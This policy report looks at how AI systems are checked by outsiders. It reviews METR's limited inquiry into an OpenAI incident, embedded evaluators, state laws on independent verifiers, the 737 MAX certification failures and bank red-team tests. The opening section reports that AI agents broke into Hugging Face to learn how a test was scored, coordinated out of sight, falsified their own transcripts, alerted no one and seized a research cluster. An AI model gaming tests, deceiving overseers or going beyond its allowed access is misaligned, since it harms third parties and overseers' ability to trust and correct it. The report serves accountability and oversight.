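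The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its response was adequate. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume testing would have needed answers to all four excluded questions.

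OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date and that the serious attacks on Hugging Face ended on the last. The dates reasonably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out much of what happened at OpenAI. By the company's own account, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and by 19 July they had taken control of one of its research clusters.

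The investigators expected to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, and soon received about 200 more. Early in August they asked for a much broader set. OpenAI said this would take too long, and METR agreed to continue with the transcripts it had if the report explained the gap.

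METR then measured the gap by picking messages at random and trying to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the team back to see about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

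On that last visit the investigators learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, but it was free to refuse, and METR would then have published without knowing about the falsification.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or question the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and barred even its own researchers from using it.

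### What METR established and what rests on OpenAI's word

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task. METR found no agent that alerted a person, and at most six that considered it.

The inquiry also clarified why the agents broke in. OpenAI had reported in July that they wanted to steal solutions to the test, but according to METR they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored. Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that a checker would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, and its August account describes the same mistake. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

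| Matter | What METR found in the records | What rests on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main board | OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts it supplied |
| Start | Agents set up the main board on 8 July | Agents had exchanged messages since May, and nothing critical happened between 26 June and 6 July |
| End | Agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Agents controlled an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July |
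| Model | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one unreleased model | OpenAI did not intend to release that model |
| Cause | Impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating | Training had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed |
| Harm to OpenAI's customers | Outside the inquiry | The incident did not affect customer data |

The biggest question that rests on OpenAI's word alone is what the company knew before the break-in. OpenAI writes that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. It says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed within days. If that is right, some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. METR could not check this account because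 the terms of its work excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The security company CrowdStrike and others outside OpenAI helped it validate its understanding of the incident, but they did so as its advisers.

The limits on dates also weakened the evidence that METR did see. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the cluster hosting it, so the agents could have altered old messages before then. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, because it had no transcripts from that week.

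Another weakness was the investigators' reliance on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand and did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help. A public investigator would face the same problem, and could reduce it by using models from more than one company.

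### Who decided what the public could read

METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. It also removed details about how it had trained and used the main model. METR and OpenAI exchanged drafts for more than three weeks.

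METR's main protection was a statement at the front of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can learn from it whether the cuts changed the findings without learning the secrets, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the statement.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

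On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents. The company's reply cited its own publications and METR's report. In a follow-up letter published by his office, Casar called the reply insufficient because the logs were still missing. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested that it "may have limited an independent audit of the incident". An individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce records, so OpenAI could offer the report of an inquiry it had helped to define instead of the evidence itself.

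### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

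OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called the conduct a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published the details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak gives a different account, in which OpenAI said in a meeting, but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.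 In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to explain why without revealing those secrets or exposing the employee. Wang gives a reason that has nothing to do with METR, so the three cases may differ. But Korbak describes a specific conversation, and OpenAI has responded only in general terms.

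Whatever the reason, the dismissals could affect the next inquiry. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it relied on staff to explain how they had assembled the data and what else existed. An employee who fears for their job may answer only the question asked and not mention gaps in the data. California's Senate Bill 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to designated people inside the company, but it does not name private evaluators such as METR. An agreement for an invited inquiry could at least state in writing what employees may tell the investigators, and bar the company from punishing those who stay within those terms.

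The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outsiders' access. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it in November, although critics found the access narrower than the company had promised.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The break-in strengthened the case for evaluators who already work inside a company when something goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluation. Its point is still right, because the main model was never going on sale and even AISI might never have received it.

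In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like that of employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, set out what would make the promise credible. The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. METR's August inquiry met the condition on payment but not the one on editorial control, because OpenAI made the final decision on what to remove.

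Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the information and report their conclusions with reasons.

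It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company, as evaluators. Under Anthropic's test of independence, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models, so Accenture would probably fail the forum's stricter test. Accenture may have useful experience of auditing companies' procedures, but a critical report on Claude could hurt a product that its consultants help clients use.

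On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that voluntary pact, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the agreements may well satisfy it while still breaking Altman's promise.

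Developers' worry about theft applies to embedded evaluators too. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on the company's premises reduces this risk, but evaluators then depend on the company's computers and permission to do their analysis. A public body with its own secure facility could copy the records and analyse them there, while the model's weights stayed with the developer.

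An embedded evaluator can learn where to look before an incident happens, but it also has more to lose than a visiting one, because it builds its staff and reputation around access that the company can withdraw. METR is less exposed than most. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and works with several developers, so losing one company would not close it. But the field relies heavily on METR. It investigated OpenAI and now works inside Anthropic, and AISI chose it to review AISI's own accident. If METR has a blind spot, it could affect all of those inquiries.

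Even evaluators with good access achieve little if nobody has to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public reports. OpenAI might claim, for example, that its monitors cover every agent in training. If evaluators publicly reported that this was false, OpenAI would face pressure, but it would still decide whether to stop the training.

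### The power to compel evidence

By autumn, public authorities had begun to use their legal powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered both companies to hand over evidence. It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The European Commission was also asking its own questions.

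An investigator with a subpoena doesn't need the company's invitation, because a company that refuses can end up in court. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so its lawyers may establish whether OpenAI misled its customers about safety without ever working out why the agents behaved as they did. Explaining the agents' behavior requires the transcripts, the model and people who know how to study them.

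California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case could cover what OpenAI's staff saw in May, which METR had to leave alone and which bears directly on what the company could have foreseen. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, possibly including the dismissed researchers. But it may take years, and a settlement could end it before the evidence becomes public. A company that expects to be sued also has less reason to invite investigators in and let its engineers speak freely.

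Air-accident investigation deals with much of this by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, take charge of the wreckage, inspect records and compel testimony without the airline's consent. The airline and the manufacturer lend their experts to the inquiry because they know the aircraft best, but the board runs the investigation and writes the findings. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute their wording. Since the airline has no say in whether the board investigates its next crash, the board can write a harsh report without losing access.

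An AI investigator with those powers could have chosen its own dates, questioned staff about May and tested the main model in a sealed environment. It would also need a law requiring developers to preserve records, much as airliners must carry flight recorders. When OpenAI rebuilt one of its systems in early July to fix a security problem, it erased the messages that agents had left there. It had good reason to make the repair, but such a law would have required it to copy the messages first. The law would have to cover models too, so that a developer could restrict access to a dangerous model but not delete it before the investigators had finished.

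The comparison with plane crashes is imperfect because a crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI company is often the first, and sometimes the only, party to know that an agent has misbehaved. An investigating body would also have to recruit from the same small pool of people as developers and existing evaluators. Neither problem justifies letting the company choose the questions.

Such a body should also be separate from any agency that approves or tests models. The safety board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so it can say when a certification decision contributed to a crash. If the regulator in the MONITOR Act had to investigate serious harm caused by a model it had approved, it would have a reason to defend its approval.

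## Delegating checks to private bodies: aircraft certification and AI verifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner's design is safe enough to fly in the US, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design. For decades Congress has let it authorise people in private companies to do some of the checking. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Several US states now plan to use private organisations to check AI systems, and their agencies, like the FAA, will need a way to tell whether the checkers have done the job well.

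### How the risk in the 737 MAX went unnoticed

Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit inside the company determine, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design meets the rules. Before that, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the company and dealt with them directly. Under the authorization, Boeing chose the engineers and its managers supervised them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

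The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Originally, MCAS could act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two different kinds of sensor triggered it. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. At low speeds, a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, could now trigger it. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

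The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. The group that decides what training pilots need, which had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, did not know either. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing's unit, which was responsible for about a third of the certification plans at first and for 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

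Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that session, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure together with the other cockpit alarms it would trigger.

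An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its delegates. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of the delegates who took part said they had perceived such pressure.

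Hiring more experts at the FAA would not have been enough by itself. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other questions, including how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

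### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The FAA must approve each delegate individually and assign its own staff to advise them. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with delegates face fines.

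In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against delegates, but that managers could still affect delegates' pay and their place on lists for layoffs. The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft for delivery, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over that job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

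Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegates, which suggests that a regulator does not have to do every check itself. But the 737 MAX shows that it needs enough expertise to check its delegates. Someone at the agency has to identify the few features that could bring the aircraft down, find out when they change, and question the assumptions behind a reassuring analysis. The FAA had fewer than 50 people overseeing the work of 1,500, so they had little chance of doing this.

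### How an independent verification organisation would work

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements. Unlike Boeing's delegates, its staff do not work for the company they check.

Kalkar and colleagues use an AI tutor for schools, built on a frontier developer's model, to show how such checks might work. An oversight body first designates the IVO for a defined kind of work, so an IVO allowed to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess a model's hacking abilities. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that names the version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence it needs. The oversight body checks that the requests for evidence are proportionate. If the company objects, it can offer other evidence, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

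The IVO's report covers only the version and use it examined, so an update or a different group of pupils calls for a new check. The IVO may report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding information. Regulators, courts and schools then decide what to do about the findings. The oversight body reviews a sample of each IVO's work. It can order an IVO to repeat an analysis at the IVO's own expense, and it can withdraw the IVO's designation.

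Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in this plan do not exist. The state laws passed so far create parts of the plan.

### Five laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Status | Who must undergo checks | Who does the checking | Which risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | IVOs that a state agency designates | Any risk from an AI system or model |
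| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nobody | Auditors on a state register | Breaches of state law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since 2026; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Injury, property damage, loss of privacy and other harms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | An auditor that the developer hires | Catastrophic risks |
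| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not law as of 4 December 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months in the July version | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Catastrophic risks |

SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. One version would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Either rule would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and would have let a private body's judgement decide, or nearly decide, whether an injured person could win compensation.

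The final statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. No developer has to use an IVO, and the state must announce that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. The statute sets a deadline of 1 January 2028 only for publishing the criteria and procedures, so the first IVO could be designated later, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* reported that date as the deadline for certifying IVOs. The state's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cyber security.

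Under AB 1405, from 2029 anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California must be registered, members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The companion law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators also relaxed this bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

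The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires each applicant to propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk and the measures it will use to tell whether a model meets it. The state's consumer protection department then decides which applicants to approve. Private bodies therefore write the safety outcomes and government approves them, although Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom the advocacy group Fathom quotes in praise of the law, describes the idea behind it as one in which "government sets the safety outcomes". To judge the proposals well, the department would need people who can recognise a lax one, but the act requires it to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

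Connecticut has the clearest rule for withdrawing approval. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. An IVO must also reassess a model after a material change to its training data, setting or use. Companies can use a verification as evidence when a private person sues them over injury or damage, but not when the state sues them.

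Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, but does not have to test any models. The framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following that framework faithfully.

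The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same audit terms in the signed law. If officials cannot read the full report, they will struggle to judge whether the audit was careful.

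The Senate's version also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. A threshold based on training computation may therefore miss some of the models that most need checking.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, would go further than Illinois by having the Commerce Department license the evaluators. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it. According to Transformer, the revised bill would let a new regulator block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards, evaluators would have more freedom to decide what counts as safe enough.

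### Why governments might prefer private checkers

Private organisations can often move faster than an agency. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, while government bodies face salary caps and funding restrictions. A private evaluator can pay market rates and take on more staff when several models arrive at once.

A market could also cover a wider range of subjects. Assessing an AI tutor takes people who understand teaching, and assessing a diagnostic tool takes clinicians. A single agency is unlikely to employ enough of both, along with experts in hacking and virology. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) adds that competition could lead to better methods, particularly for standard tests that need no sensitive information. An evaluator that finds a cheaper or more accurate way to measure a risk can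 win business, if customers want accuracy.

Recent politics has strengthened the case for private verifiers in the US. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The paper proposes private auditors under government oversight. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

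CAISI's experience supports this argument. The administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Five private evaluators with their own funding would have been harder to silence, but they would still have reason to fear the administration if they needed a federal licence. A state licence would give them more protection from federal pressure, though a state cannot give them access to classified information.

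### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

Under the Illinois law, a developer hires and pays its own auditor, and SB 813 allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses. Both forbid payment that depends on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, even without a written agreement.

Credit ratings show how delegating checks to private bodies can go wrong. Before the financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on them, and the securities lost much of their value when house prices fell. AI developers could likewise go to another verifier if the first did not approve their system.

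A developer can compensate an IVO with computing power instead of cash. A small IVO could not afford as much computing power as OpenAI gave METR for its inquiry, and accepting it from the developer would give the IVO a new reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Kalkar and colleagues propose breaking the link by having developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay it after each agreed stage of the work. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

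The Federation of American Scientists has a similar plan for a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Its fee would be voluntary, which makes the plan easier to start but weaker, because a company could leave after a bad report or never join. Facebook's owner, Meta, gave $130 million to a trust that funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. The board does not negotiate its budget with Meta each year, but it still depends on the company to add money to the trust.

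Economists have tested a scheme of this kind on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that assigned auditors at random to some plants. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much each contributed.

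The Gujarat result is encouraging, but inspectors there could check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney. AI evaluations are harder to check because two competent teams can honestly reach different scores for the same model, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did on school maths problems. An overseer would have to examine how the evaluator ran the test as well as the result.

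Accounting gives the proposal only limited support, because the US has a working model for funding an overseer but has found it much harder to take the choice of auditor away from large companies. Public companies pay a compulsory fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, but they still choose and pay their auditors. After the financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies, and the commission never set one up.

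Assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and one of them has a conflict, a random draw changes little. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the common fund on training and on grants for new entrants.

### Evaluators who think alike

Even if developers didn't pay evaluators, the two groups would still have social ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning in research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that evaluators and developers could form a "monoculture". People who trained together and read the same work tend to worry about the same dangers, so they may all overlook another one, however honest they are.

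SB 813 could build this outlook into the rules. The state must set up working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria for IVOs. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but the agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". It makes sense to include engineers, since they know how the systems work, but a person who has lost a benefit because of a faulty system may notice a problem that neither they nor the safety experts have thought to measure.

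More varied teams would help. For AI tools that people with disabilities will use, Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal to include disabled people in red teams and to test the tools in homes and workplaces as well as laboratories. They would also forbid IVOs to sell advice to the companies they assess, and bar people from evaluating a company if they or a close relative own shares in it. They acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to detect than financial ones.

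Proficiency tests could reveal some shared blind spots. Forensic laboratories test their staff on samples with known answers, sometimes mixing them into ordinary casework so that analysts do not know which cases are tests. An organiser could likewise plant a backdoor in a model, give the model to several IVOs, and see which of them found the backdoor. If they all missed it, the fault would probably lie in their shared methods. Such a test can only measure skill at finding problems the organiser has thought of, so organisers should not come from the same circle as the IVOs.

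### Which harms get checked

Illinois sets almost the same threshold for catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft federal bill, but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Neither covers people wrongly denied a job by a faulty system. Kalkar and colleagues fear that if the first laws fund only checks on catastrophic risks, evaluators will build their methods and careers around those risks, and schools and employers will find nobody able to assess the tools they buy.

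The authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from a wider remit. Their concern is still reasonable, because demand shapes a young profession. But there is also a good argument for starting with catastrophic risks. Discrimination laws already apply when an employer uses software to reject people, and existing regulators can enforce them, whereas few public bodies anywhere can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature with money for one new programme might sensibly spend it on catastrophic risks.

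Connecticut's pilot covers injury, property damage and privacy, and lets applicants propose to check any of them. The weakness is that IVOs will decide which harms to check, probably according to what companies will pay for. It's possible that no IVO would apply to check a harm that falls on people who are not the companies' customers. Legislators could reserve one of the five places for an IVO that covers such a harm.

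### Which checks government should do itself

Stein and colleagues looked for patterns in nine existing auditing systems, eight in the US and one in the EU, and recorded who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The systems cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

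Public bodies did more of the checking where mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry, because there were fewer products to check. Aviation and nuclear cyber security met these conditions. Private auditors did most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous, less dangerous and easier to test.

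Stein and colleagues infer from this that government, or experts it appoints, should carry out the most critical tests of advanced AI, which are those that bear on national security, involve sensitive information or need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could check a company's management procedures, most of its security and its scores on standard black-box tests, with a public body overseeing them. Illinois partly fits this division, since its private auditors examine procedures, but the state has no public evaluator to carry out the most critical tests.

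The study estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of public staff for this work. It started from the number of people doing similar jobs elsewhere and adjusted for the size of the American AI industry, which it put at $25 billion in 2024:

| Field | Public staff | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cyber security | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

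Technical specialists made up 70 to 90 per cent of the staff in aviation and medical devices. A single AI threat might need up to a dozen auditors.

The estimates are rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The study scales 40 people in nuclear cyber security up to as many as 2,000 because that industry is small, but an industry's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to test a model. The AI industry has also grown far beyond $25 billion since 2024. The study counts fewer than 30 public staff overseeing company accounts, which seems to leave out the hundreds of employees at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Supervising private auditors may therefore take many more people than the study suggests.

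The study's deeper limitation is that it describes how governments divide the work without measuring whether the division succeeds. It lists aviation among the fields where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. But Boeing's employees handled most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and the FAA was too little involved with MCAS to judge it. Counting an agency's formal duties, or even its staff, does not show whether anyone there understands the most dangerous part of a design.

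The two groups of researchers also disagree about whether an overseer should run evaluations itself. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the body that designates IVOs from doing so, because it might favour its own methods or compete with the organisations it supervises. Stein and colleagues want public institutes to build expertise by doing audits. The 737 MAX case supports Stein and colleagues' view on this point, since people who never test a model will find it hard to see what a tester has missed. The conflict of interest is manageable if one public body designates IVOs and another, such as CAISSI, repeats a sample of their tests and reports what it finds.

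CAISSI could not do this at its present size. Stein and colleagues put the salary of an American nuclear cyber security analyst at $122,000. At that rate, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for about 80 people and leave nothing for computing. The states have provided even less. SB 813 appropriated no money, and neither it nor the Connecticut act sets up a public laboratory that could repeat an IVO's tests.

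## Bank security tests: adversarial testing required by law

The largest banks in the EU must normally let skilled attackers try to break into their computer systems at least once every three years. The banks hire and pay the attackers, as AI developers would hire private verifiers under the new American state laws. But a public authority decides which banks to test, can reject the attackers a bank proposes, and follows the attack from week to week.

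These exercises are a demanding form of penetration testing, in which a company authorises specialists to break into its systems. In an ordinary test, the specialists usually look for technical flaws in a single system. In a threat-led test, they imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack a particular bank, and target its staff and procedures as well as its computer systems.

### From a British scheme to a European law

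The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* described it as the first of its kind led by any central bank. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test starts when regulators select a firm as part of their regular supervision, when a firm asks for one, or when regulators request one after an incident.

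In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. The ECB wanted to prevent countries from developing incompatible schemes, which would have made cross-border banks repeat much the same test in each country.

The European Union then made testing a legal duty through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), closely follow TIBER-EU. Financial authorities had therefore practised the method for years before the law required it, whereas the EU wrote the AI Act's duties before authorities had that kind of practice.

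### One test from start to finish

The ECB oversees these tests for the eurozone's most important banks. According to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB keeps a list of banks that must be tested and updates it every year. These are mainly banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system. For each test, the ECB appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, either from its own staff or from a national authority. The Commission encourages authorities to choose people who are not currently supervising the bank, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

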